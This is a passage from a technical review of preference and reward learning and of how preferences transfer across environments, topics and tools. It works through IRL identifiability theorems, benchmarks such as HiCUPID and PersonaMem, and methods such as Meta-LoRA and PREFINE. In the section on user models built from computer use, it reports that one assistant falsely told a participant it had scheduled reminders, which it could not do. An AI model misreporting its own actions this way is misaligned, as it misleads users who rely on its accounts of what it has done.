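Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent acts in the environment where it learned, because the remaining reward functions have the same best policy there. They may have different best policies in another environment.

Suppose a tight airport connection works 80% of the time. One user gives 10 points to making it and −20 to missing it, for an average of 4. Another gives 5 points to making it and 0 to missing it, which also averages 4. If the safe alternative is worth 1 point to each, both choose the tight connection. At a different airport, where the connection works only half the time, the averages are −5 and 2.5. The first user now prefers the safe option and the second still prefers the tight connection, even though they made the same choice at the first airport.

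Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ. For the actions affected, the learned reward could have any average value in the new environment, however much behaviour the agent saw in the old one. The proof lets the reward vary freely with the starting state, the action and the resulting state. If an agent scores outcomes by a few known features, its reward can vary much less, so the theorem doesn't rule out transfer, but any guarantee of transfer depends on the agent having the right features.

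### Watching one person in several environments

An agent can reduce this ambiguity by watching the person in another setting. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a grid of squares. Someone always takes the shortest path to square x, which passes through square y, so they may value only x or they may value both. When the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the person goes to y, which shows that they value y too.

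Amin and Singh distinguish this kind of ambiguity from differences that never affect behaviour, such as counting rewards in cents instead of dollars. They prove that an observer can remove the first kind, to within an error ε, using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering direct choices between states. It then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between those two, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. One environment can test many states at once, so 1,000 states and an error of 0.01 require about 27 environments.

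The assumptions are strong. The person must act optimally, and the reward must depend only on the state. The observer must see what the person would do in every state and be able to set the probability that each action leads to each state. A travel assistant doesn't have that last ability, because it can choose which flights to show a customer but can't offer a flight that has a 30% chance of going to Rome.

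Real observers also have limited data, which weakens the result. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward ε-transferable if, in every environment of interest, the policy that is best for it loses at most ε, measured by the true reward. They show that a reward can fit behaviour almost perfectly and still fail in a new environment. In one environment with two states, actions have no effect on what happens next, and in another they have almost none. The exact opposite of the true reward explains behaviour perfectly in the first and almost perfectly in the second, but it leads the agent to the wrong state in a third environment, where actions do matter.

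Their main theorem concerns two environments that are different enough:

ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ/2)]

ε̂ measures how far the observed behaviour is from optimal under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants of the problem. In each environment, some changes to the reward leave behaviour the same. The angle θ measures how much these undetectable changes differ between the two environments. At 90 degrees, the guarantee is about 66 times tighter than at 10 degrees for an equally good fit. With only one environment, the paper guarantees transfer to similar environments, and part of the possible loss remains even when the fit is perfect.

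Both theorems assume that every state has at least some minimum chance of being visited, and that people take every action with some probability but favour better ones in a known way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, so a useful guarantee may require an extremely close fit.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the flight and train example, because they assume a weighted sum of known features. Their bound on the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other reflects combinations of features that matter in the new environment but that none of the observed environments can reveal, and no further data from those environments reduces it. For the two travellers, the quantity that decides the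 train choice splits the same way:

p − 2s = 1.5(p − s) − 0.5(p + s)

More flight choices improve the estimate of p + s and leave the error in p − s where it was.

The method picks the environment that should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. In a set of 100 mazes, a simple version did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes with unreachable goals. The simulated person then wandered at random, which showed that none of the other squares mattered to them. The version that the theorem covers took about 60 demonstrations to catch up because it begins by cycling through the mazes.

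All these theorems cover tasks that have the same states and actions but differ in what the actions lead to. Flight and hotel booking also differ in their states and actions, so the results apply only if the agent can describe both tasks in shared features. The theorems assume the agent already has that description.

### What a user's words add

A user can also break the tie between price and stops by mentioning one of them. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built an agent that uses such wording to infer preferences. If someone asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also expensive, the choice alone could mean that they like JetBlue, high prices or both. Saying "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive flight" suggests that the airline matters more to them.

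The agent treats a request as a mixture of two aims:

P(words | w, options) = α P_action + (1 − α) P_reward

P_action is the probability of the words if the speaker only wants to identify the best flight on the list. P_reward is the probability of the same words if the speaker wants to describe general preferences. The experiments set α to 0.5. Bayes' rule then updates a single set of weights over several rounds, each with new flights.

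Suppose the two travellers both want the same flight, which is cheaper and direct. When they only want to identify it, they are equally likely to say "the cheap one" or "the direct one". When they describe their preferences, they name the feature they care about. With α at 0.5, the stops traveller says "the direct one" 75% of the time and the price traveller 25%. Hearing "the direct one" therefore raises the probability that the speaker is the stops traveller from 50% to 75%, although the choice of flight revealed nothing about which traveller was speaking.

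To test the agent, Lin and colleagues paired crowdworkers in a booking game. One player received weights on eight flight features and described the flight they wanted from three options, and the other tried to book it. Models then used these requests to predict the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three, with no new requests. A model that used the requests only to identify the flight the player meant was right 52.8% of the time. One that used them only as descriptions of preferences reached 57.8%, and a model that used them both ways reached 59.1%. Knowing three of the eight weights perfectly would give 60.2%.

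What people said helped most in the early rounds, because they tended to mention their strongest preferences first. Later they often repeated themselves, but each new choice still gave some information about the other features.

Real customers may reveal less about their preferences than these players did. The game awarded points when the assistant later guessed correctly without help, so players had a reason to explain their preferences, and the test used only the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813. Even so, some players wrote messages like "i like the flight that is $64", which identifies a flight without saying why the player likes it. The players were also assigned preferences rather than using their own, and every test involved only flights.

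*Masked IRL* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots. A language model reads the user's instruction and marks irrelevant features, and training then discourages the reward from depending on them. When the instruction is vague, the language model uses the user's demonstrations to clarify it.

### Frugal at work but not on holiday

Even if the agent knows a user's weights in one task exactly, the user may have different weights in another. An extra $100 might lower someone's rating of an option by 1 point when they book for work but by only 0.2 points when they book a holiday, so a single estimate pooled across both tasks would fit neither.

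Shopping records suggest that a person's spending preferences often differ between product categories. In *Multi-TAP*, Kang and Lee (2026) labelled each shopper as a low, medium or high spender in each category, relative to that category's prices. Shoppers' labels often differed between electronics categories, and in several pairs, such as car products and GPS devices, only about 31% of shoppers had the same label in both. If the labels divided shoppers into equal thirds, about 33% would match by chance.

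These are among the weakest pairs, and a label based on one or two purchases is unreliable. How much someone spends also differs from how much weight they give to price. A music lover who gives price the same weight in every category may still buy expensive headphones and a cheap GPS device, because they care more about sound quality than map quality. The data are good evidence that the label "buys expensive things" transfers poorly between categories, but weaker evidence that people value money differently in each one.

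An agent can partly transfer a preference from one task to another. Suppose an extra $100 in price lowers a person's score for an option by 0.5 points on average, both at work and on holiday, and the size of this drop varies equally across people in both settings. If the correlation between people's work and holiday drops is 0.3, the best linear estimate of the holiday drop for someone with a 1-point drop at work is 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65 points. The estimate would be 1 point if the correlation were 1, and the population average of 0.5 if it were 0.

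Preferences shown in one context can mislead an agent in another. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) simulated people who preferred different settings of a wearable robot under different conditions. Sharing evidence between conditions helped when preferences changed smoothly from one condition to the next. When they didn't, evidence from one condition made predictions in another worse, which is called negative transfer. The same problem arises in conversations, and *CUPID* (2025) tests whether language models can work out from earlier feedback which of a user's preferences belongs to which context.

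Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the underlying preference often stays the same while the importance of a feature changes. A person who wants a kitchen robot to be safe cares about its distance from the stove only when the stove is hot. Their method learns this adjustment separately, by showing people two situations and asking in which the robot better respects a feature such as distance from the stove. The robot can then reuse the adjusted feature when it learns how a person trades safety against speed.

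With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as other methods to reach the same accuracy. The comparison excludes questions from a preliminary stage, which used 100 in the experiment with one context-dependent feature. In a further study, twelve people successfully taught their own adjustments, but these differed from person to person, so a robot can't learn one set for everybody.

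The same reply could explain the frugal worker's choices. The worker may dislike wasting their employer's money, in which case they should also choose cheap software for the office. Or they may think comfort is wasted on a short trip, and most of their work trips are short. Either explanation adds a feature so that a fixed set of weights can account for the worker's choices, and both fit every trip so far. To tell them apart, the agent would have to see what the worker books for a long work trip or a short holiday.

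## Limiting adaptation to a new domain when examples are few

An agent needs a rule for how much a few examples from a new domain should change what it learned elsewhere. Suppose the agent that learned from the frugal worker's business trips now receives data on two holiday bookings, both expensive. Adapting fully to them may lead it to disregard price for every holiday, although both trips may have been for anniversaries. But if it ignores the bookings, it will keep offering cheap hotels.

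Evidence from the wrong person or topic can make an agent perform worse than no evidence. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) tested models on real questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. GPT-4o mini scored 0.468 out of 1 with no history, 0.471 with the asker's earlier questions and 0.374 with those of another user chosen at random. On lifestyle questions, even the asker's own history lowered the score, from 0.511 to 0.488.

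*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models stored facts about a user, then asked questions to which some of the facts were irrelevant. The irrelevant facts distorted answers at a median rate of 53%. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause this, so the rate in ordinary conversations is probably much lower. Incomplete evidence is a problem too. In *LUNAR* (2026), strong models did well on questions spanning several domains when they saw evidence from all of them, but their scores fell sharply when they saw evidence from only one.

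In *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) propose PAC-Bayes-regularized Meta-LoRA, a method that limits how far a model adapts when it has few examples.

### What a LoRA adapter changes

Retraining all of a language model's weights for each user would be expensive. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves each table of weights W unchanged and adds a small correction:

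W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. B and A together are called an adapter. Their product has the same shape as W but can change it in only 16 independent directions.

Wang and colleagues add adapters of this kind, with about 7 million numbers in all, to two tables in each layer of Llama 3 8B. Overfitting is a much greater risk here than in Meta Reward Modeling, which fitted only two numbers per user. Each example is a question with a response that suits the user, rather than a comparison as in earlier methods, and training makes that response more probable.

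### A penalty for leaving the starting point

The adapter's starting values, θ₀, come from training with two loops, as in MAML. Here each task is one user's conversations on one topic, and the inner loop takes five gradient steps.

The new part is a penalty based on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's future error by how far it has moved from a prior. Here the prior P₀ is a bell-shaped distribution centred on θ₀. Adaptation moves the centre to θ and gives a new distribution, Q, of the same width. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of K examples:

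R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √([KL(Q‖P₀) + ln((K + 1)/δ)] / 2K)

KL(Q‖P₀) = ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2σ²

R is the average loss on future cases and R̂ is the loss on the examples, both on a scale from 0 to 1. KL is the squared distance moved, divided by twice the prior's variance. Average future loss is at most the loss on the examples plus an allowance that grows with the distance moved and shrinks with the number of examples.

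Suppose δ is 0.05 and a move has a KL of 2. With one example, the move raises the allowance by 0.33, from 1.36 to 1.69. With ten examples, it raises the allowance by 0.09, from 0.52 to 0.61. The same move therefore has to improve the fit much more to be worthwhile when there is only one example.

Wang and colleagues replace the square root with a simpler upper limit, in which the cost of a move is proportional to 1/K. The inner loop then minimises the loss on the examples plus a penalty on the squared distance from θ₀. The strength of the penalty is:

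γ = (1 + αH) / K

H is the starting model's average uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of one) in the example responses. It is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if every token in its vocabulary is equally likely. The experiments set α to 1, so if H is 0.5, γ is 1.5 for one example and 0.15 for ten.

The number of examples matters more than H, which can at most double the penalty. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, choosing among 360 equally likely tokens at every step gives an H of 0.5, and choosing among ten gives only 0.2.

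The penalty is also heavier on the parameters that affect the example loss most, and training determines how freely the penalty lets the early, middle and late layers move. The penalty has no effect on the first of the five steps, because its gradient is zero at the starting point.

### Why the bound is not a guarantee

The theorem covers a model that draws its parameters at random from Q, but the deployed model always uses Q's centre, θ. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no guarantee for the deployed model. The proof also doesn't cover H or the sensitivity weights, which they add separately. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases. That assumption would be false if a user's first five questions about food all concerned one dinner party.

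Even for the random model, the bound is weak at these sample sizes. The loss cannot exceed 1, so an allowance above 1 is uninformative. With δ at 0.05, the allowance is above 1 for one or two examples even if the parameters don't move, and at least 0.69 for five. Also, the loss measures how well the model predicts the wording of responses, which is only indirectly related to whether the user likes them. The bound is a reason to shrink the penalty as examples accumulate, but only experiments can show whether this helps.

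### Separate descriptions of the user and the topic

The method represents the topic numerically and the user by a text summary, which a language model writes from the user's conversations on other topics. The summary covers preferences such as how much detail the user likes. To train the model, Wang and colleagues hold out one topic at a time. They reward summaries that raise the probability of the user's responses on that topic relative to generic responses, and penalise summaries that reveal which topics the conversations covered.

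The topic description is a soft token, a list of numbers that takes the place of a word in the model's input without corresponding to any word. The researchers first describe each training topic by its subject matter, its conversational style and the usual form of its responses, including their length. For a new topic, the method mixes the descriptions of up to five similar topics and converts the result into one soft token. A user's preference for evidence could then stay in the summary, while the token steers the model towards statistics for finance topics and product reviews for beauty topics.

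The two descriptions have different roles, but their content can overlap. The model responds to the token, giving 6.5% of its attention to the correct topic's token and 3.3% to one from a dissimilar topic. This doesn't show that the token helps the model express the user's preferences.

### Results on held-out topics

The main test uses HiCUPID, a dataset that Mok, Kim and colleagues built with GPT-4o for *Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants* (2025). Each of its 1,500 invented users has one preference or experience, such as liking soccer, in each of 25 topics and reveals it indirectly in conversation. Wang and colleagues trained on ten topics, including technology and religion, and held out politics, music, finance, beauty and food. On LaMP-QA, their main results are for two held-out topics, parenting and interpersonal questions.

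The table shows win rates with five examples from the held-out topic. On HiCUPID, the win rate is the percentage of responses that an automated judge preferred to the dataset's own personalized answer, counting each tie as half a win. PROPER adapts the model to groups of users before individuals, and DEP represents preferences as a list of numbers.

| Method | HiCUPID, training topics | HiCUPID, held-out topics | Reported loss | LaMP-QA, parenting | LaMP-QA, interpersonal |
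| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.6 | 27.9 | 14.66 | 46.2 | 44.7 |
| DEP | 68.8 | 57.4 | 11.44 | – | – |
| PROPER | 76.3 | 63.4 | 12.98 | 59.6 | 59.1 |
| Meta-LoRA with the penalty | 79.4 | 73.2 | 5.98 | 69.9 | 67.8 |

On HiCUPID, the method scored 5.98 points lower on held-out topics than on training topics, while DEP, the best competitor on this measure, dropped 11.44 points. (The drop calculated from the printed win rates is 6.2, a difference too small to matter.) The method's lead over PROPER grew from 3 points on training topics to 10 on held-out ones. On LaMP-QA, the method dropped 5.45 points and PROPER dropped 12.75.

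HiCUPID has only one question about each user's preference on each topic, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they obtained five examples and separate test questions. LaMP-QA has no reference answers, so it is unclear which responses served as examples and what the model's responses were compared against.

### What the examples and the penalty add

The next table gives average win rates for versions of the method on the five held-out HiCUPID topics. The first four rows add one part at a time.

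| Version | No examples | Five examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written summary only | 55.8 | 59.3 |
| With the topic token | 59.0 | 63.4 |
| With an ordinary meta-learned adapter | 59.2 | 68.4 |
| With the penalty (full method) | 59.5 | 73.2 |
| Full method, constant in place of 1/K | 55.9 | 69.6 |
| Full method, without H | 57.6 | 70.8 |

With five examples, the topic token, the adapter and the penalty each add 4 to 5 points. The examples improve results by 13.7 points with the penalty, compared with 9.2 without it, which supports restraining adaptation.

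The evidence for scaling the penalty by 1/K is weaker. Replacing 1/K with a constant lowered the win rate by 3.6 points with five examples. It lowered the win rate by the same amount with no examples, when the model doesn't adapt and the penalty isn't used, so the scaling seems to help by producing a better starting point during training. Whenever the model did adapt at test time, it had five examples, so 1/K was also constant. Comparing the two versions with one example and with ten would better test whether the scaling helps at test time.

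Some of the gain from examples may not be real. By the paper's definitions, the version with only the written summary never uses the five examples, but it still scores 3.5 points higher in the five-example column, possibly because the two columns come from different test questions.

Wang and colleagues also report two win rates for the full method with no examples. The 59.5% in the table is the average over the five held-out topics. The other figure comes from a curve on which the win rate rises with the number of examples, from 54.7% with none to 66.9% with one. They don't explain why the two figures differ. The curve may include only users with at least ten examples, since each larger set of examples contains the smaller ones.

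### Users with no history

For users with no conversation history, the method won 43.5% of comparisons and the best competitor, OPAD, won 20.7%. With no history to summarise, the method uses a fixed text stating that no stable preference is known, so the gain must come from the topic token and the starting point. These make it better at guessing what people in general want from an answer on that topic. The result therefore doesn't show that the method infers a new user's preferences, and Wang and colleagues accept that it cannot do so until it has some evidence.

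### What the automated judges reward

A win rate of 43.5% is surprisingly high for a model given no information about the user, because GPT-4o wrote the competing answers with the user's preference in its prompt. This suggests that the judge also rewards qualities unrelated to the user, such as good writing. An answer as good as the reference should score 50%, and no method in Mok and colleagues' own tests scored above 52% on questions about a single preference. The 73.2% score may therefore partly reflect qualities unrelated to the user.

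The judge may reward answers for mentioning more personal details, since its instructions make personalization a main criterion. In an example from the food topic, a user asks how to relax after a busy day. The method suggests a walk through a historic neighbourhood, a history book and bubble tea, which uses nearly all the information it has about the user. Wang and colleagues present this as better than a competing method's suggestion to read about urban design. But many of Mok and colleagues' human evaluators noted that people could prefer a general answer to an over-personalized one.

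On LaMP-QA, Wang and colleagues use a judge that compares two responses directly. Salemi and Zamani had rejected direct comparison because their judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, changed its choice in 78% of cases when they reversed the order of the responses. Wang and colleagues randomise the order, which removes the bias on average but leaves noise in the verdicts. If 78% of verdicts depended only on order, no method could win more than 61% of the time, so Wang and colleagues' newer judge, Qwen3 32B, is probably more consistent.

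They also compared this judge's scores with human ratings of 100 cases from each dataset and found correlations of 0.92 on HiCUPID and 0.87 on LaMP-QA. This is good evidence that the judge applies the criteria much as other people would, but weaker evidence about the users' own preferences, because HiCUPID's users are invented and the raters for LaMP-QA had not asked the questions. In MemoryCD, Zhang and colleagues compared predictions with customers' actual ratings and reviews instead of using a language-model judge, partly because such judges are inconsistent and favour their own output.

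### Uncertainty about words and about the user

H measures the model's uncertainty about wording, which can differ from its uncertainty about the user. Suppose an example response recommends bubble tea. Many drinks are plausible just before the word "bubble", so the model's uncertainty is high there and strengthens the penalty, although this word reveals more about the user than any other. Stock phrases are easy to predict, so they weaken the penalty, although they reveal nothing about the user. If the model assigns "coffee" a high probability, its uncertainty at that point is low even if the next word is "bubble".

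The number of examples is also a rough measure of evidence, because five nearly identical examples weaken the penalty as much as five varied ones. Repeated comparisons similarly made VRF more certain about a user.

Removing H lowered the win rate by 2.4 points with five examples and by 1.9 points with none, so most of H's benefit also seems to come from a better starting point. A direct test would check whether H is higher for users whose preferences the adapted model gets wrong.

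### Transfer between subjects

The domains in these experiments are conversation topics, and the agent always acts by writing text. The results therefore cover transfer between topics but not between action spaces.

HiCUPID may not test whether preferences in one subject predict those in another. Mok and colleagues drew one preference per topic for each user, apparently without linking them, so a user's taste in technology would not help predict their taste in food. Only general skill at writing a personalized answer would then carry over. LaMP-QA is more informative because real people's questions about different subjects can reflect the same concerns.

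## Written preference rules that guide different kinds of action

A preference stored in an adapter or a list of numbers is hard to reuse when the available actions change. A written sentence is easier to reuse, because a language model can read "prefers changes that can be undone" both when it edits files and when it books a flight. The agent still has to write the right sentence, find it when it is relevant and work out what it implies for each action.

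### From three corrections to a refundable fare

Suppose an assistant is tidying a user's software project, and the user corrects it three times. When it deletes an old script, the user asks it to restore it and move it to an archive folder. When it overwrites a settings file, the user asks it to make a backup first. When it edits the main version of the code, the user tells it to work on a separate branch, which is easy to discard.

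The agent looks for what the corrections have in common and writes the rule "prefers changes that can be undone". It stores the rule with the three corrections so it can check the rule against later evidence.

PREFINE, which Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026) introduced in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, uses a language model in two roles to maintain a written description of a user's preferences. After each conversation, a generator proposes a new description based on the old one, the conversation and its tool calls. A verifier then compares the proposal with the user's whole history. It checks that the proposal is supported by the evidence, worded generally enough, possible for an agent to act on and consistent over time. If a proposal fails, the generator revises it, up to five times. In tests, the verification mattered more than the repeated revision.

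The user now asks the agent to book a flight. A search for similar past conversations would probably miss the user's earlier corrections, which mention scripts and branches but not travel. An agent can avoid this by including a short list of general rules in every prompt. It then has to apply the rule about preferring changes that can be undone to the options in the booking tool, where the closest match is a refundable fare.

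The rule doesn't specify how much extra the user would pay for a refundable fare. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the rule applies to travel. If it does, the user would pay up to $100 extra, and if it doesn't, up to $10. The average is 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $10 = $73, so the refundable fare is a reasonable choice at $40 extra but not at $90. When the extra price is close to $73, the agent should probably ask.

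### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

The agent could also have written "keep old versions of project files", which fits all three corrections but doesn't apply to flights. "Is cautious" also fits the corrections, and it would lead the agent to book the refundable fare. But it might also lead the agent to buy travel insurance, choose a five-hour layover and ask permission before deleting its own temporary files.

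A rule can have the right breadth but be based on the wrong reason. The user may want a record of every change, or may not yet trust the assistant with deletions. The corrections fit both explanations, just as the traveller's choices fit a preference for either cheaper or more direct flights. Neither explanation is a reason to pay for a refundable fare.

A good summary of a person's preferences can help a robot place objects that were not in the examples. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), an early household robot project, gave a language model a few examples of where one person keeps things. In one case, a yellow shirt and white socks went in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt went in the closet. The model wrote the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then used this rule, without the examples, to put black socks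 in the closet.

The benchmark had 96 scenarios, each with four to ten examples and an equal number of new objects. When the model first summarized the examples as written rules, it put 91.2% of the new objects in the right place, compared with 78.5% when it worked directly from the examples and 45.6% when it used only common sense. With rules written by people, it placed 97.5% correctly, so the model's summaries still lost some information from the examples.

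Narrow rules caused some of the failures. One older model placed 84.1% of the example objects correctly but only 75.7% of the new ones, because it was more likely to list the individual objects than to name a category.

On the real robot, the rules also made objects easier to recognise. An image classifier identified 95.5% of objects correctly when it chose among the rule's categories, such as light-coloured clothing, compared with 70.7% when it chose among the names of individual objects. The robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly.

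TidyBot's rules about where objects belong applied to new objects, but they didn't determine whether the robot should set an object down or toss it. The researchers gave the model separate examples for that decision, and it wrote a separate rule from them.

Summaries helped here, but Ryan and colleagues found that real people's past choices between chatbot replies predicted their new choices better than a description based on those past choices did. One likely reason is that the TidyBot researchers built their scenarios around criteria that fit in a sentence, such as material or season, while someone's taste in chatbot replies may be hard to state that briefly.

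### Confidence in each statement

An agent that acts on written statements also needs to know which ones to trust. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that infers statements about a person from emails or screenshots. A language model gives each statement a confidence score from 1 to 10 and a second score for how quickly it will go out of date. When new evidence arrives, the system retrieves related statements and revises them.

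In one example, the system noted that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and later that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It gave each statement a confidence of 6, then merged them into "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10, which seems high for two observations.

To test the confidence scores, 18 people let the system process their last 200 emails, then judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as true, including all those with a confidence of 10. The Brier score was 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that revised statements without retrieving related ones. Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence.

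Shaikh and colleagues describe the system as well calibrated, but its Brier score only weakly supports this. Assigning 76% confidence to every statement would have scored 0.18. In a second study, five people ran the system on their computers for five days. They rated 79% of its statements as true, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% confidence to every statement. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, since an underconfident agent asks unnecessary questions rather than acting on false beliefs. But an agent would need to recalibrate the system's confidence scores before using them in a calculation like the one for the refundable fare.

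Participants judged whether statements were true, not whether they predicted choices elsewhere. From one participant's food deliveries, the system concluded that the person valued convenience and would pay for it, which could be true when they order dinner but not when they book flights. Other users' statements focused too much on one part of their lives, such as a hobby or a recent purchase.

The second study also included an assistant that acted on the statements. It had inferred that one participant enjoyed planning trips, so it offered a few ideas for a honeymoon instead of a complete itinerary. But about 21% of its suggestions were on the right track but poorly carried out, and it told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, which it could not do.

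### Ten past interactions per user

*PersonaAgent* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well written descriptions work when a user has little history. The agent turns the user's history into a persona, a system prompt that combines a description of the user with instructions for using tools. To improve the persona, the agent answers the user's three most recent queries. A language model then compares these answers with the user's own and rewrites the persona to reduce the differences.

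The persona then guides what the agent looks up. In one example, the agent has to predict how a user would tag a film about a magical remote control. It finds nothing on Wikipedia, so it searches the user's past tags. The persona emphasises humour, and the agent picks "comedy" over "sci-fi".

The cold-start test gave the agent ten past interactions per user. The table compares it with the best of three other methods.

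| Task | PersonaAgent | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing which paper a researcher cited | 84.5% correct | 80.2% |
| Tagging films | 47.6% correct | 42.8% |
| Categorising news | 75.6% correct | 71.4% |
| Predicting product ratings | Off by 0.30 stars | 0.33 stars |

The users were new, but their history always came from the same kind of task as the test. For example, ten film tags helped predict the next film tag, not a product rating. The cold-start comparison also left out plain prompting without user information. In the main test, on users with long histories, plain prompting had an error of 0.295 stars, so an error of 0.30 isn't clear evidence of successful personalization.

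### Preferences about how the agent works

Some preferences concern the agent's conduct rather than the result, such as whether it asks before it acts. These should be among the easiest to apply to new tasks, because an agent can ask questions in almost any task. Under our user's rule, for example, the agent should probably confirm a non-refundable booking as well as a permanent deletion.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced PPP, which trains an agent by reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first is for completing the task. The second adds 0.05 if all the agent's questions are easy for the user to answer, but subtracts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that takes real effort to answer. The third adds 0.05 if the agent follows the user's preference about how to interact and subtracts a penalty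 if it doesn't.

In the coding version, a model with 36 billion parameters learned to find the functions in a program that need changing, given a vague description of the problem. Each simulated user had one of 12 preferences, such as answering only multiple-choice questions. The tests added eight preferences absent from training. Across all 20, the score for finding the right functions rose from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100. The agent followed the user's preference in 89.3% of the sessions in which it asked a question, up from 69.1% before training.

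The eight new preferences were mostly about format, such as wanting questions in Italian, without commas or with a joke. The agent got better at following them during training. A version trained without the preference reward eventually got worse, and the share of its questions in a requested data format fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. But users state these preferences, so the agent has to follow an unfamiliar instruction rather than infer what someone wants.

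Sun and colleagues also tested the trained agent on a harder task with different available actions, in which it had to edit the code and pass tests instead of only locating functions. On 100 vaguely described problems, the success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and most of the agent's questions were easy to answer. With precise descriptions, the success rate fell slightly, from 56% to 53%. These results suggest that the skill of asking useful questions carried over, but they don't show whether the agent kept following users' preferences while it edited code.

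In one study, 33 programmers used the agent to fix real software problems. They judged that it matched their preferences in 67.7% of sessions, more often than the original model or GPT-5 did. They rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. Some complained of too many questions, or of generic ones.

*PrefIx* is a benchmark that tests whether agents can infer such preferences without being told. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) defined 31 preference settings, such as wanting to confirm every step or to give all the information at the start. They treated confirmations and explanations as tool calls, just like file searches or bookings, so they could compare the agent's calls with those a user with a given preference would want.

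Four models each worked through 283 cases with simulated users. In one condition, the model received a sample history containing indirect feedback, along with instructions to infer the user's preferences. In the other, it received only generic instructions. The history and instructions raised the average rating for following preferences by 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5, and ratings of the wider user experience by 7.6%. The preference rating rose 32% for Gemini 3 Flash but only 4% for Kimi K2.

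The tested models also acted as judges. As a check, five volunteers rated 20 interactions, and their scores for preference-following correlated well with the judges' (0.75). A bigger problem is that the two conditions differed in both instructions and history. Swapping the histories, as Byrne and colleagues did, would separate their effects.

### A short memory or the full history

A written preference rule is much shorter than the history behind it, but it leaves out detail. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *PersonaMem-v3* across conversation, recommendation and agent tasks. Their 200 synthetic users are based on more than a million anonymised social media events. Each user has a history across Instagram, Facebook, Threads, a chatbot, a companion chatbot and a calendar.

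The researchers used GPT-5.5 to infer each user's preferences and discarded those with too little support. An explicit action such as a like added 1 point of support, and an implicit one such as a long view added half a point. A long-term preference needed 20 points if its evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, while a short-term one needed 3. By this standard, our user's three corrections would support only a short-term preference.

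Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent that searches the history, had the highest overall score of the eight configurations, 53.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% when it read the full history, using about 417,000 tokens per query, and 49.4% when it read a written memory instead, using about 5,300. The table shows how much the difference depended on the task.

| Task for GPT-5.5 | Full history | Written memory |
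| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering a question in a personalized way | 46.6 | 57.7 |
| Adjusting when a preference has changed | 73.1 | 79.7 |
| Replying to a friend's message | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| Ranking posts for the user's feed | 33.4 | 29.8 |
| Finding a vaguely remembered post | 48.8 | 6.2 |

The written memory kept general tastes but lost most of the information the model needed to find a particular post. An agent that may need both kinds of information could store the rule with links to its evidence, as in the example of the three corrections.

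A rule can also remain in memory after the preference it describes has expired. GPT-5.5 still relied on expired preferences in 25.7% of cases with the written memory and in 51.4% with Mem0, a commercial system that stores short facts and retrieves the ones most relevant to a query. Retrieval by relevance can return a fact about a cruise in response to a question about holidays, even long after the user has dropped the idea.

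Whether a written memory makes an agent apply preferences too broadly seems to depend on the model. On three tests of whether agents left out personal information where it didn't belong, a written memory lowered GPT-5.5's score from 75.4% to 71.0% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 57.0% to 69.9%.

Jiang and colleagues tested many kinds of action, including reposting content from one app to another and warning the user about a likely mistake. But the agent could use the user's history from every platform, so the scores don't isolate how well a preference shown on one platform guides actions on another.

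### Preferences shown with some tools and tested with others

The most direct test of that question is MPT, the benchmark that Yoon and colleagues built alongside PREFINE. Each user has a history of about 15 conversations in which an assistant called tools, such as a restaurant search or a car rental. The assistant then has to fill in a detail missing from a new request. In one example, the user has chosen a cheap restaurant, a free attraction and a compact car, and now asks for a flight. The history contains no flights, so the assistant has to infer that the user would want economy class.

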